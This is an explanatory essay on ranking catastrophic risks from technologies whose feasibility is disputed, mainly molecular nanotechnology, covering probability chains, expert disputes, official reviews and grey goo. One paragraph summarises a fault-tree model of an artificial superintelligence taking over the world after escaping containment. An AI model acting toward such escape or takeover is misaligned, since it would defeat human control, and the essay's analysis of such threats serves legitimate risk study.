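# Ranking catastrophic risks from technologies that may not be feasible

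## What is being ranked, and why disputed feasibility makes it hard

Catastrophic risk ranking means comparing dangers that could do very great harm across the world, usually so that a government, foundation or research institute can decide where to spend limited money and attention. Most entries on such a list are known to exist, such as nuclear weapons, dangerous viruses and asteroids. Others are technologies that nobody has built, and some qualified scientists think a few of these are impossible to build. An analyst has to either compare these disputed technologies with hazards whose existence no one questions, or leave them off the list and so take a side in a scientific dispute.

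The best documented case is molecular nanotechnology, which the American engineer Eric Drexler proposed in the 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. Drexler imagined assemblers, tiny machines that would build objects by mechanically positioning reactive molecules so that they bond in chosen places, a process called mechanosynthesis. Drexler's later and narrower proposal, atomically precise manufacturing, centres on the nanofactory, a machine the size of a desktop or larger that would build large objects to atomic precision from a limited range of materials. Because one nanofactory could make another, the main fear is that a very small industrial base could produce new weapons quickly and cheaply. A more sensational fear is grey goo, a scenario in which self-replicating machines consume the living world to copy themselves. *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2015), published by the philanthropic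 funder Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), found no scientific consensus on whether the technology is feasible even in principle.

### What a ranking is for

In *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), Bostrom and Cirkovic give the usual reason for comparing dangers, which is that attention is scarce and protection costs money. People who study each danger alone tend to focus on the one or two that have caught the imagination of the public or experts, and to neglect others that are worse or easier to reduce. They may also adopt a precaution that lowers one risk but raises the total risk.

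The biggest danger on the list is not automatically the best place to spend. Baum and Barrett (2018), in *Towards an Integrated Assessment of Global Catastrophic Risk*, compare the funder's task to packing a knapsack: from many possible actions, each with a cost, choose the set that lowers the probability of catastrophe most without exceeding the budget. They score an action roughly as

(probability of catastrophe without the action − probability with it) ÷ cost × severity.

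A large risk scores badly on this measure if nobody knows how to reduce it. Some actions, such as stockpiling food and building spare capacity into supply chains, help against many disasters at once. Baum and Barrett point out that the relative sizes of the risks matter less for these actions. The dispute over whether nanofactories are feasible therefore matters little when deciding whether to stockpile food, but it matters a lot when deciding whether to fund work that is useful only if nanofactories can exist, such as planning how to control them.

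Published thresholds for what counts as "catastrophic" differ widely. Bostrom and Cirkovic count an event that kills 10 million people as a global catastrophe, but not one that kills 10,000, and they deliberately leave the range in between vague. Baum and Barrett also report a 1999 definition that requires the death of at least a quarter of humanity, which today would mean some two billion people. The 1918 influenza pandemic meets the first definition but not the second. Baum and Barrett regard such cut-offs as arbitrary and think the lasting effect on civilisation matters more. A ranking still needs a stated threshold, because a technology might be quite likely to cause 10 million deaths but very unlikely to cause two billion.

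American law defines catastrophic risks without numerical thresholds. In the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security*, global catastrophic risk means the risk of events "consequential enough to significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale", and existential risk means the potential for human extinction. The listed threats include pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid impacts, and accidental or intentional threats from emerging technologies. The same 2022 legislation requires an official assessment of these risks, with a report to Congress every ten years after the first. The research organisation RAND (2024) published an assessment under that law, covering the next 30 years. The period chosen can greatly affect the ranking of a technology that does not exist yet, since a machine that first appears in 2090 adds nothing to a thirty-year risk but may dominate a hundred-year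 one.

### Three questions about feasibility

When two experts disagree about whether a technology is "possible", they may be answering different questions. One is whether the laws of physics and chemistry allow it. Another is whether anyone could build a working version. A device that breaks no natural law may still be impossible to engineer because its parts jam, its errors accumulate faster than it can correct them, or no sequence of steps leads from existing tools to the finished machine. A third question is whether the technology will arrive by a given date, which depends on the first two and on money, interest and luck.

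A yes to one question implies a yes to the question before it. If a nanofactory is running in 2050, then the engineering works, and if the engineering works, then physics allows it. So the probability that it arrives by 2050 cannot exceed the probability that the engineering is workable, which cannot exceed the probability that the machine is physically possible. But someone can be certain that physics permits a machine and still think it very unlikely to arrive this century.

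Open Philanthropy separated the question of whether atomically precise manufacturing will ever be possible from the question of when it might arrive. The five people its staff interviewed generally found some form of the technology plausible in principle, but only two, including Drexler, thought a version powerful enough to be dangerous might arrive within a decade, and only with substantial investment and agreement about how to proceed. Summarising these views as "experts are sceptical" would have hidden the difference between doubting that the technology is possible and doubting that it is near. A funder needs to know which doubt experts hold, because a remote danger calls for occasional monitoring that an impossible one does not.

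### The probability chain

The three questions fit into a short calculation:

P(catastrophe) = P(feasible) × P(built by the date | feasible) × P(catastrophe | built)

The upright bar means "given that". "Feasible" here means both physically possible and workable as engineering. An analyst can split the first factor into the probability that the machine is physically possible and the probability that the engineering works if it is. The product is the chance of crossing the analyst's chosen threshold. Severity, meaning how far the harm would go beyond that threshold and whether humanity would recover, is a separate judgement.

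A hypothetical example shows how much the first factor, feasibility, can affect a ranking. Suppose two analysts agree that a machine, if feasible, has a 20 per cent chance of arriving within thirty years, and that its arrival would bring a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe. They disagree only about whether the chemistry makes the machine feasible. One puts the probability of feasibility at 50 per cent, which makes the risk of catastrophe 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.05, or 1 in 200. The other puts it at 1 per cent, which makes the risk 1 in 10,000. If an undisputed danger on the same list has a probability of 1 in 1,000, the first analyst ranks the machine above it and the second ranks it well below.

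Two mistakes are easy to make with the chain. The first is to count the same doubt twice. A forecaster who gives a 10 per cent chance of a nanofactory by some date has normally already allowed for the possibility that nanofactories cannot work, so multiplying that figure by P(feasible) gives a lower risk than the forecaster believes. The second is to use different machines for different factors. A more modest machine is more likely to be feasible but can probably do less harm, so multiplying the feasibility of a modest nanofactory by the destructiveness of a universal assembler does not give the risk from either. This mistake is a real danger in this field, where Open Philanthropy could not tell whether published criticisms of molecular nanotechnology also applied to atomically precise manufacturing.

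Analysts of other technologies have used the same structure. Baum and Barrett describe a fault tree, which is a diagram of the conditions that must hold for a disaster to happen. The disaster in their tree is a takeover of the world by an artificial superintelligence, an AI far more intelligent than any human. The first condition is that such an AI is physically possible. The later conditions are that someone creates an AI able to improve itself, that containment fails, and that the resulting AI uses its power in a way that ends in catastrophe. Baum and Barrett think much of the value of such a model comes from laying out its assumptions for people to examine, and they warn that the numbers put into it will often be uncertain.

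### Why the first factor is unusual

Bostrom and Cirkovic defend including dangers that may be physically impossible. Their example is particle colliders, which a few people feared might destroy the Earth. They write that the objective risk is probably zero, but that anyone who is less than certain of this still faces a subjective risk. They compare this to a cave that might hold a lion, which it can be rational to stay out of even if it is empty.

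Whether a technology is feasible is mostly a question of unknown fact rather than chance. Fox and Ulkumen (2011) trace this distinction to the seventeenth century. Pascal and Fermat dealt with chance when they worked out how to divide the stakes of an interrupted game, since the outcome can differ each time people play. Pascal's wager on belief in God instead concerned a fact that is either true or not. *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (National Academies, 2023) calls the first kind of uncertainty aleatory (inherent randomness) and the second epistemic (lack of knowledge). The laws of chemistry determined whether a nanofactory was possible long before Drexler wrote about one. Whether the engineering is workable is slightly less clear-cut, because it depends on what counts as an achievable tool, but that too is mostly a matter of discovery.

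Research can therefore change the first factor, unlike the odds of a fair coin. But the National Academies caution that further study sometimes uncovers sources of uncertainty that nobody had noticed, and the range of the estimate should then widen.

Asteroid risk also depends on a fact that is largely settled already, because any particular rock either is or is not on course to hit the Earth. But astronomers can use craters and telescope surveys to estimate how often impacts happen. Bostrom and Cirkovic note that if the record showed impacts of some size about once every thousand years, that alone would justify a probability of about 0.1 per cent for the next year. No such record exists for nanofactories, because chemistry is the same everywhere and the question of whether it allows them has only one answer.

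The two kinds of risk also accumulate differently over time. If an impact has an independent 0.1 per cent chance of happening each year, the chance of at least one in a thousand years is about 63 per cent, and it keeps rising towards 100 per cent over longer periods. For a technology with a 10 per cent chance of being feasible, the total can never exceed 10 per cent, however long the period, because there is a 90 per cent chance that the danger is zero in every year. Compounding a small annual probability for such a technology over centuries therefore gives the wrong answer.

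If a whole field relies on the same wrong assumption, counting how many experts agree will not reveal the error. The National Academies explain that intelligence agencies often want at least two independent ways of confirming an event, but sources that seem independent may share a bias or unrecognised assumption, and then the second source does not expose the error. If fifty chemists reject a machine for the same reason, their agreement adds little evidence beyond the reason itself. The same is true of fifty enthusiasts who have all relied on one book. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that its own review leaned substantially on Drexler's perspective because so few other people had worked on the subject.

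### Risk and uncertainty

Disputed feasibility is mainly a case of what economists and philosophers call uncertainty. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the economist Knight (1921) reserved the word "risk" for cases in which people know how outcomes are distributed across a group of similar instances, as insurers do with house fires. He called the rest "uncertainty", which he said usually arises because a situation is too unusual to group with others. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, decision theorists speak of risk when they know the possible outcomes and can put probabilities on them, of uncertainty when they know the outcomes but have at best partial or imprecise probabilities, and of ignorance when they do not know all the outcomes. How people would use a working nanofactory may well be a case of ignorance.

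Numerical probabilities are still appropriate here. Hansson (2004) argues in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* that the only clear-cut cases of known probability are textbook ones such as fair dice, and that almost every real decision is a decision under uncertainty that someone has simplified. The forum essay *Risk and uncertainty* goes further and disputes that there is a sharp line between risk and uncertainty, because so much depends on loose phrases about whether a probability is "known". Knight similarly conceded that, when only a single case is at issue, people express their opinion as a proportion of successes in a number of trials and act on it as they would on any other probability.

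It seems right that an analyst can put a number on feasibility, and that refusing to usually hides a number the decision implies. But the distinction does show how little evidence the number rests on. A 1 per cent chance estimated from a thousand years of craters and a 1 per cent chance estimated from a few interviews look identical in a table, but next year's evidence could easily raise the second to 20 per cent. Bostrom and Cirkovic nonetheless warn against studying only the dangers that suit rigorous methods, because that would leave out many of the largest.

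### Two ways to be wrong

An analyst ranking a disputed technology can make two kinds of error. A wrongful dismissal is an expert verdict that a technology is impossible or remote, which events later refute. A false alarm is serious concern about a technology or effect that turns out not to exist or not to work. Statisticians call these errors false negatives and false positives, and reducing both at once requires better evidence.

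Scientists ordinarily guard more against false positives than false negatives, because a false claim that enters the body of knowledge distorts later work, while a true effect that researchers miss can wait for a better experiment. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts this with regulation, where wrongly believing a substance safe may be disastrous. It gives the example of asbestos, whose danger regulators disregarded because there was no proof that it caused lung disease. When the proof came, it was often too late to prevent severe damage. The parallel with disputed feasibility is loose, since nobody doubted that asbestos existed, but the habit of treating "unproven" as "safe" is the same. Missing an existential risk would be even worse, because nobody would survive to learn from the mistake. Such concerns lead some analysts to apply precautionary rules to technologies whose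 feasibility is disputed.

False alarms also do harm, mostly by diverting attention. *Neuroethics for Fantasyland or for the Clinic* argues that speculative scenarios in the ethics of brain research took up effort that could have gone to problems in the treatment and care of patients. Banning an impossible machine would sacrifice none of the machine's benefits, but a clumsy ban could also block useful related work, such as building small structures from DNA.

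It is also not enough to point out that a disaster might happen. *Great Uncertainty About Small Things*, an essay on future nanotechnology, says that arguments from the mere possibility of a good or bad development especially need critical appraisal. Anyone can make such an argument for an unlimited number of dangers, and a budget cannot cover them all. The essay argues that when specific knowledge is limited, more depends on the structure and validity of the arguments.

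A false alarm about feasibility is also harder to discover than a wrongful dismissal, which becomes obvious once somebody builds the machine. The false alarm may never be exposed, because we would expect forty years without a nanofactory if nanofactories are impossible, but also if they are just very hard to build and few people have tried.

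## Splitting the claim and weighing the experts' arguments: molecular nanotechnology

Scientists have argued since the 1980s about whether molecular nanotechnology is feasible, but they have often had different machines in mind. Four claims need separate answers:

- A near-universal assembler could build almost any stable arrangement of atoms.
- A nanofactory could build large objects to atomic precision from a limited range of materials.
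- A free-living replicator could feed on its surroundings and copy itself outdoors, as a bacterium does.
- A series of achievable steps leads from today's tools to at least one of these machines.

An argument against one claim may not apply to the others. For example, a factory that works only with carbon and silicon is not a universal assembler, and a desktop machine that needs purified chemicals and a power supply could not survive outdoors.

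### What Drexler claimed

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Drexler wrote that assemblers would let people "build almost anything that the laws of nature allow to exist". In the passages that Open Philanthropy quotes, assemblers build a complex object by bonding a few atoms at a time to its surface. Drexler also wrote that assemblers could not build everything that could exist, but one of his section headings used the phrase "universal assembler", and critics attacked that stronger idea.

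Drexler's technical book *Nanosystems* (1992), which grew out of his doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), makes a narrower case. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Eric Drexler, January 23, 2015* (2015), he explains that *Engines* covered a wider range of possibilities with a less conservative standard of proof, whereas *Nanosystems* argued for manufacturing systems with fewer input materials and fewer applications. The later book is also where the performance figures come from:

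| Capability | Claimed figure | Rough meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Positioning reactive molecules | about 0.1 nanometres | less than the length of a carbon–carbon bond |
| Speed of one mechanosynthetic device | over 10⁶ operations per second | more than a million steps a second |
| Building a 1 kg object | under 10⁴ seconds | under three hours |
| Doubling the stock of production equipment | under 10⁴ seconds | under three hours |
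| Computing | 10¹⁶ instructions per second per watt | ten million billion instructions for each joule |
| Tensile strength of large parts | over 5 × 10¹⁰ pascals | around a hundred times that of structural steel |

A kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²⁵ atoms. A single device that placed atoms one at a time, at a million per second, would need more than a trillion years to place them all. A factory would need about 5 × 10¹⁵ such devices working at once, with very few mistakes, to finish within 10⁴ seconds. So the speed, error rate and waste heat of the whole system matter as much as whether any one reaction works.

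Drexler has since given a faster estimate for copying. If parts spaced one nanometre apart move through a device at 10 centimetres per second, the device can carry out 100 million reactions a second. He cut this rate by a factor of 100 to allow for the rest of the system, and still concluded that a metre-sized nanofactory could make the parts for another in about 1,000 seconds, given enough energy and cooling.

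Much of the danger depends on these speeds. GiveWell, a charity evaluator that helped to run Open Philanthropy's inquiry, spoke with Chris Phoenix, co-founder of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology. He pointed out that a factory able to copy itself in a day could become a billion factories in a month (*A conversation with Chris Phoenix on August 20, 2014*, 2014). A factory that needed a year to copy itself would have only about a thousand descendants after a decade. An objection that shows only that the machine would be slow can therefore rule out most of the risk, even if the engineering works.

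### Fat fingers, sticky fingers and water

Drexler's best-known critic was Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering the carbon molecules called fullerenes. In Scientific American's *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots* (2001), Smalley asked how soon we would see Drexler's robots and answered, "The simple answer is never."

He had two main objections. The "fat fingers" problem is that a machine's grippers are made of atoms too, so there is not enough room around a reaction for all the grippers needed to control every atom taking part. The "sticky fingers" problem is that an atom has to bond to a gripper to be carried, and may then not come off in the right place. Both phrases were in use before 2001. They appear in the Los Angeles Times' 1997 interview *Scientists Pursue an Atomic Bricklayer*, in answer to a question about what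 stood in the way of universal assemblers. The interviewee was describing a little robot that picks up atoms and sticks them in patterns.

Drexler replied that he had never proposed such a robot. Rudy Baum (2003) introduced an exchange of four letters between the two men in *Nanotechnology*, a feature in the magazine *Chemical & Engineering News*. In the opening letter, Drexler wrote that his machines would position reactive molecules rather than individual atoms. Enzymes, the proteins that speed up reactions in cells, and ribosomes, the structures that assemble proteins, do precise chemistry without such fingers, and he argued that assemblers would not need them either.

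Smalley answered that larger building blocks have the same problem, because each brings several atoms that could go astray. He agreed that an assembler using something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry, but he said that enzymes and ribosomes work only in water and so cannot make anything that is chemically unstable in it. He noted that living things make no silicon crystals, steel, copper, aluminium or titanium. He also asked where the machine would get its enzymes, and how it would detect damaged ones and correct errors.

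In his second letter, Drexler described a nanofactory that would contain no enzymes or living cells. Conveyors and positioning devices would bring molecules together, so the molecules would not have to drift through a liquid until they met. Atoms within a molecule would stay attached to their neighbours, so the machine would not have to hold each atom separately. Keeping molecules apart until they were meant to react would also prevent most unwanted reactions. Drexler claimed that, with well-chosen molecules, such a machine could carry out a million or more steps a second as reliably as a computer switches its circuits.

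Smalley accepted that a robot arm could make two molecules react by pushing them together, but said that it would usually be the wrong reaction. He had seen no convincing argument that more than "a very, very short list" of reactions would work reliably. He thought the arm would need a tool much like an enzyme at its tip, and that any such tool would need a liquid.

The two men agreed more about the chemistry than their tone suggests. Both thought that controlling each atom with a separate finger was impossible and that mechanical force could cause reactions. They disagreed about how many reactions would go as intended, and whether those would be enough to build a factory.

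Smalley had good reason to worry about controlling the atoms in a reaction. Twenty atoms have sixty coordinates, three for each atom, while an arm holding a rigid object can set only six quantities, three for position and three for orientation. Drexler answered that chemical bonds constrain most of the remaining coordinates, and that designers can avoid reactions in which they don't. Both points seem right, but chemists still have to calculate and test particular cases to find out how many useful reactions exist.

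Smalley's objection about water is weaker. It works against a machine that uses tools from living cells, but Drexler's nanofactory was not that kind of machine. To rule out the nanofactory, Smalley needed to show that every precise chemical tool requires a liquid, and his only evidence was known enzymes. GiveWell's *A conversation with Philip Moriarty on September 3, 2014* (2014) includes a counterexample in which researchers working in a vacuum swapped a tin atom on a microscope tip for a silicon atom on a surface.

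Two physicists who doubted much of Drexler's programme still thought Smalley had failed to refute it. In remarks that Open Philanthropy quotes, Richard Jones wrote in 2004 that the exchange was not the "killer blow" sceptics had hoped for. Philip Moriarty said in 2011 that Smalley had raised some important criticisms but misunderstood key aspects of mechanosynthesis. The two "fingers" objections seem to rule out a machine that assembles loose atoms one by one, but not the nanofactory. Smalley's doubt about the length of the list does threaten the nanofactory, and the letters did not settle it.

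Both men also had reasons beyond chemistry to care about the result. According to Baum, Smalley believed that talk of dangers threatened public support for nanotechnology, and in his last letter he accused Drexler and those around him of having "scared our children". Drexler believed that failing to develop molecular manufacturing would amount to unilateral disarmament. He asked twice for an independent scientific review, which would have been more useful to an analyst than further letters.

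### Thermal motion, sticky surfaces and the route from soft to hard

Richard Jones, then at the University of Sheffield, raised a different objection in Physics World's *The future of nanotechnology* (2004). He argued that engineers cannot simply shrink familiar machines, because different forces dominate at small sizes. For a submarine a few nanometres long, water would behave like an extremely viscous liquid. Surrounding molecules would constantly knock the submarine about, an effect called Brownian motion, and its parts would flex at random. Surface forces would probably make it stick to the first thing it touched.

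Jones was describing devices that work in water at ordinary temperatures, so these points count most against free-living replicators and tiny medical robots. A factory with a vacuum inside would avoid viscosity and bombardment by water molecules. But heat would still make its parts vibrate, and moving surfaces could still stick together or create too much friction.

If a tool behaves like a weight on a spring, a standard formula gives the typical distance that thermal vibration moves it from its intended position: √(kT/s), where k is Boltzmann's constant, T is the absolute temperature and s is the stiffness of the spring. At room temperature, a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre gives a distance of about 0.02 nanometres, well within the 0.1 nanometres that Drexler specified. A stiffness of 0.1 newtons per metre gives 0.2 nanometres, which is longer than a carbon–carbon bond, so the tool would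 often meet the wrong atom. Mechanosynthesis therefore requires stiff machinery, but heat does not rule it out.

Drexler and Jones agree that the most promising place to start is with "soft" machines that use biological materials such as DNA, because these can assemble themselves. But the machines' lack of stiffness creates a problem for this route. Drexler told Open Philanthropy that the parts of his proposed first device, a molecular 3D printer working in liquid, would wobble too much to position small molecules accurately.

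His plan is to use that printer to build better machines and move gradually towards "hard" ones. Engineers would introduce mechanical transport while the machines still worked in liquid. At an intermediate stage, machinery would control a molecule's position, while Brownian motion turned the molecule until it fitted. Later machines would use less and less liquid. Drexler has not written much about this transition, which is the step Jones doubts most. In GiveWell's *A conversation with Richard Jones on September 30, 2014* (2014), Jones considered it completely unclear how anyone would get from soft machines to hard ones, but he also thought it impossible to rule the step out on specific technical grounds.

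Jones wrote in Physics World that Drexler's approach did not fundamentally contradict any physical law, but was "the least likely to deliver results" of the approaches he compared. He added in 2008 that if rigid nanomachines could work only in a vacuum at low temperatures, their economic importance would be "virtually nil". That conclusion seems too strong for factories, since chipmakers already use vacuum chambers to make products that work outside them. His argument is more persuasive for products that themselves contain tiny moving parts, including many of the weapons and medical devices people have imagined.

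### Surface chemistry and the range of materials

Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham, works with scanning probe microscopes, which can move individual atoms with a very fine tip. His criticism is especially helpful because he accepts Drexler's starting point. In *Nanotechnology* (2005), his introduction to the transcript of a public debate at Nottingham, he called computer-controlled chemistry with single atoms and molecules "demonstrably valid".

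He thought *Nanosystems* lacked the detailed sequence of reactions needed to build with a particular material, which he compared to a computer's machine language. At that time nobody had carried out even the most basic reaction in the book, mechanically pulling a single hydrogen atom off a surface.

The choice of material matters because atoms at the surface of a crystal have fewer neighbours than those inside. Their unused bonds can make the surface rearrange or react in the wrong place. *Nanosystems* concentrates on diamond surfaces covered in hydrogen, which occupies the unused bonds. Moriarty argued that only a narrow range of materials would be suitable for mechanosynthesis, and that claims about making virtually anything were "fundamentally flawed".

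Nine years later he told GiveWell that atomically precise manufacturing was probably feasible in principle for a relatively narrow set of materials. He thought silicon more promising than diamond-like materials because large, flat silicon surfaces with few defects are easier to prepare. He also listed several unsolved engineering problems. Researchers would have to make larger objects, work much faster, correct errors and see what they were building. They would need to know exactly which atoms were at the end of the microscope's tip, and to restore them when they changed.

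Moriarty's argument rules out the near-universal assembler but not a limited nanofactory. Drexler can accept much of it, since he also says that a nanofactory would not make every possible object. But he expects nanofactories to match or exceed modern industry's whole range of products. He argues that this would take far fewer elements than industry uses now. About a third of all non-radioactive elements went into the latest Intel processor in 2015, for example, but manufacturers choose many of them to suit today's production methods.

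Open Philanthropy could not tell how much Moriarty and Drexler really disagreed. The answer would affect estimates of both whether the technology is feasible and how dangerous it could be, because a factory that could make only a few silicon structures would be much less useful to someone who wanted to make drones or uranium centrifuges.

### The Royal Society and the National Research Council

Two official bodies have given verdicts, but neither examined the question at length. The British government asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to study nanotechnology in general. Their 2004 report discusses ideas related to molecular manufacturing only on pages 28 and 109.

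Page 28 places fears of uncontrolled replication in "the realm of science fiction" and says that the working group had seen no evidence in peer-reviewed literature that such machines were possible. Page 109 says that most scientists thought a mechanical, self-replicating nanorobot was impossible. Open Philanthropy found that these pages cited only the Drexler–Smalley correspondence, a paper by Phoenix and Drexler, and the opinion of the Harvard chemist George Whitesides. Whitesides doubted that an assembler could handle the energy its reactions would absorb and release.

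The Royal Society's *Nanotechnology offers benefits but risks must be assessed* (2003) reports that many participants at a workshop for the working group's study thought self-replicating nanorobots were "likely to be physically impossible". This is evidence of widespread doubt about these robots, but much weaker evidence about a desktop factory, which the two pages do not consider separately.

The working group also relied on Smalley's "fingers" objections, which have the weaknesses already described. Its statement about peer-reviewed literature should be read with care, because Drexler had published theoretical papers on molecular manufacturing in scientific journals, including the Royal Society's own *Philosophical Transactions* in 1995. The working group may have meant that there was no experimental evidence, which would have been a fairer criticism.

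The US National Research Council considered a question closer to the nanofactory, whether directing chemical reactions to chosen sites could support large-scale manufacturing. Congress had asked for a review of the federal nanotechnology programme, and the resulting 2006 report, *A Matter of Size*, spends four pages on this question. According to Open Philanthropy, the committee identified no specific technical flaw in Drexler's calculations. But it did not think the calculations could reliably predict what a real system would achieve, including its speed, error rate and energy efficiency.

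The committee explained that Drexler's work was hard to judge because experimenters had not demonstrated many of its key ideas. It compared the work with Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 study of space rockets and with modern studies of space elevators that would hang from carbon nanotube cables. Rockets later reached space and nobody has built a space elevator, so the comparison does not show whether Drexler's ideas are feasible. The committee recommended funding experiments that could connect the theory with practice.

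The British report argued mainly against a self-replicating robot, while the American committee said that it could not predict how well atomically precise manufacturing would work. The first is therefore only weak evidence against the nanofactory, and the second is a reason to give a wide range for its probability.

### The Open Philanthropy interviews

The Open Philanthropy inquiry drew mainly on interviews with Drexler, Phoenix, Jones, Moriarty and Adam Marblestone, an MIT researcher who also advised Open Philanthropy. They generally agreed that some form of the technology was plausible in principle, partly because living cells contain molecular machines. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Adam Marblestone on August 27, 2014* (2014), Marblestone describes cells as a proof of concept for roughly, but not completely, similar abilities. He thought many of Drexler's specific ideas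 might be wrong but that nobody had disproved the basic one.

That agreement is quite limited. Ribosomes are molecular machines that make proteins in water, but their existence does not show that rigid machines can make diamond in a vacuum at a million steps a second. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that it did not fully know which features each person thought realistic, such as the range of materials, the size of the products and the speed of production. It called the question unsettled because it knew of no generally accepted proof or refutation, and it had not tried to judge the technical arguments itself.

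The choice of people matters too. Two of the five were leading advocates, and none was a practising synthetic chemist, although Smalley's remaining objection was about chemistry. Nick Beckstead, who prepared the inquiry, disclosed that he had worked with Drexler at Oxford. But a wider survey might not have helped much. Moriarty told GiveWell that few nanoscientists knew Drexler's work well, and that nobody had formally published a comprehensive summary of the criticism. The best collection was on Jones's blog, which included a debate of about fifty pages between Moriarty and Phoenix.

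### Grey goo

Grey goo needs its own probability, because it requires a free-living replicator. In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler warned that tough artificial bacteria could outcompete real ones and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". His analogy was that early transistor computers beat the best vacuum-tube machines because they had better components.

But a replicator needs much more than good components. Phoenix told GiveWell that it would need a tiny mobile nanofactory, an equally small machine for processing raw materials, an efficient computer to control it and a way to harvest what it needed. It would also have to be too small for people to clean up easily. Marblestone similarly pointed out that manufacturing at this scale relies on pure, highly processed ingredients, whereas grey goo would have to use whatever materials it found.

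Jones doubts that anyone could design a better organism than evolution has. In Physics World he argued that billions of years of evolution have adapted life extremely well to the physics of small things, but he acknowledged that evolution might not always find the best solution. His argument gives reason to doubt that better designs are possible but doesn't rule them out. Solar panels, for example, already capture a larger share of sunlight than leaves do, but a leaf grows from air, water and soil, and nobody knows how to make a solar panel do the same.

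In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators* (2000), the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas estimated how quickly grey goo could spread. Replicators would give off heat as they broke down and rebuilt living matter, and Freitas assumed that they would use about 100 megajoules per kilogram. If they worked slowly enough to warm the planet by only about 4°C, which he put near the threshold for immediate detection, they would need about 20 months to consume the biosphere. Faster replicators would warm the planet more and be easier to notice. Grey goo that consumed the biosphere in "a matter of days" therefore seems unlikely to go unnoticed, but the calculation does not show that grey goo is impossible.

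Phoenix and Drexler argued in *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* (2004) that molecular manufacturing does not need free-living replicators. A nanofactory can make the parts of another nanofactory even though none of the small devices inside it can copy itself alone. In *You have been 'grey gooed'* (2004), Drexler described such a factory as a bulky machine with a fan and small rubber feet, no more mobile than a desktop printer. Since these factories would be simpler and more efficient than runaway replicators, he saw no incentive to do the difficult work of designing a replicator.

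Some people took this as a retraction, including the Royal Society's working group, which wrote that Drexler had "retracted his position". But *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004), the Institute of Physics press release about the paper, quotes a statement that runaway replicators are "theoretically possible according to the laws of physics". The paper weakens the case for fearing an accident but does much less to rule out a deliberate attempt. Phoenix told GiveWell that someone would probably try to make grey goo eventually, though he expected other dangers from nanofactories to come first.

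Grey goo might not require a nanofactory. Jones told GiveWell that if he had £100 million to spend on soft nanotechnology, he would consider how to make something like artificial bacteria, which would in some ways resemble grey goo. Proving that rigid nanofactories cannot work would therefore not rule out every artificial replicator. An analyst should estimate the risks from nanofactories and artificial replicators separately, but allow for the possibility that building one would make the other easier to build.

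### Three different meanings of "it won't happen"

An expert who dismisses a technology may mean that it contradicts known physics, that there is no known way to build it, or that nobody is working on it. These claims affect different parts of the probability chain, so an analyst should ask which one the expert means.

If a machine contradicts known physics, we should give it a probability close to zero, and more money would not help. Smalley made roughly this claim about assemblers, but his argument was strong only against machines with a finger for every atom. The main difficulty Jones raises is the lack of a known route. This lowers the probability that the engineering is workable, and it lowers the probability of arrival by a particular date even more, because someone has to find the route first.

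A lack of work on a technology mostly affects when it will arrive, and a decision to fund it could quickly change the estimated date. In 2014 Phoenix estimated that spending on atomically precise manufacturing was about $1 million a year. The US nanotechnology programme had a budget of more than $1.5 billion for 2015, but there was no focused effort to build a nanofactory.

Drexler and Jones disagree about how much this neglect has slowed progress. Drexler told Open Philanthropy that misconceptions about feasibility and the lack of a coordinated programme were holding the field back. Jones told GiveWell that progress had been slow mainly because the science was hard. He estimated that scanning tunnelling microscopy, a crucial part of the hard route, had probably received around £1 billion.

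The absence of a nanofactory is some evidence that the engineering may not work if Jones is right to count that money as a serious attempt, but it is much weaker evidence if Drexler is right that nobody has attempted the coordinated project. Expert doubt may also have helped cause the neglect. Phoenix said that scientists working on the idea began to face career limits in the mid-1990s, partly because others doubted it was possible, and Marblestone said many avoided the field for fear of damaging their careers. An analyst who lowers the probability once because experts are sceptical, and again because few are working on the problem, may count some of the same doubt twice.

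## Reading the laboratory evidence

When the National Research Council called for experiments in 2006, there was very little laboratory evidence about mechanosynthesis. Much of the current evidence comes from three papers that the Canadian company CBN Nano Technologies released between December 2025 and June 2026. An experiment helps settle a dispute only if the two sides would have expected different results, so it matters what the critics had said could not be done.

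### From moving atoms to making bonds

A scanning tunnelling microscope holds a very sharp tip just above a surface. A small electric current crosses the gap and changes steeply with distance, so a computer can use it to make a picture of the surface. The tip can also move atoms, and in 1990 IBM researchers used such a tip to write the company's initials in xenon atoms on nickel. This didn't test Smalley's argument, because xenon atoms sit loosely on the metal without forming chemical bonds.

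*Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues, 2025), the first of the CBN papers, describes later experiments that came closer. Researchers learned to knock single hydrogen atoms off silicon with electrons from the microscope's tip, then let a gas react with the exposed spots. They used this method to make transistors from single atoms. But gas molecules arrive in random orientations, which limits what the method can build. Other groups joined organic molecules on metal surfaces, where it is difficult to make anything that isn't flat.

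Advocates of nanofactories wanted to place carbon on diamond. In the early 2000s Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle started the Nanofactory Collaboration, which hoped to have commercial nanofactories by 2030. A computational physicist who writes under the name titotal reviewed its record in *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* (2023). Almost everyone in the collaboration worked on theory. One of their simulations tested a tool that held a pair of carbon atoms. The version with germanium at its tip left the carbon on the diamond in only one of five runs. In a later simulation that used a more advanced method, that version succeeded every time.

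The only experimental team was Philip Moriarty's at Nottingham, which began work on diamond in 2008. He told titotal that ten months' work had produced only a few poor images. Flat diamond surfaces are hard to prepare, and a damaged tip has to be moved to a metal sample for repair and then back. His group switched to silicon, where it had more success.

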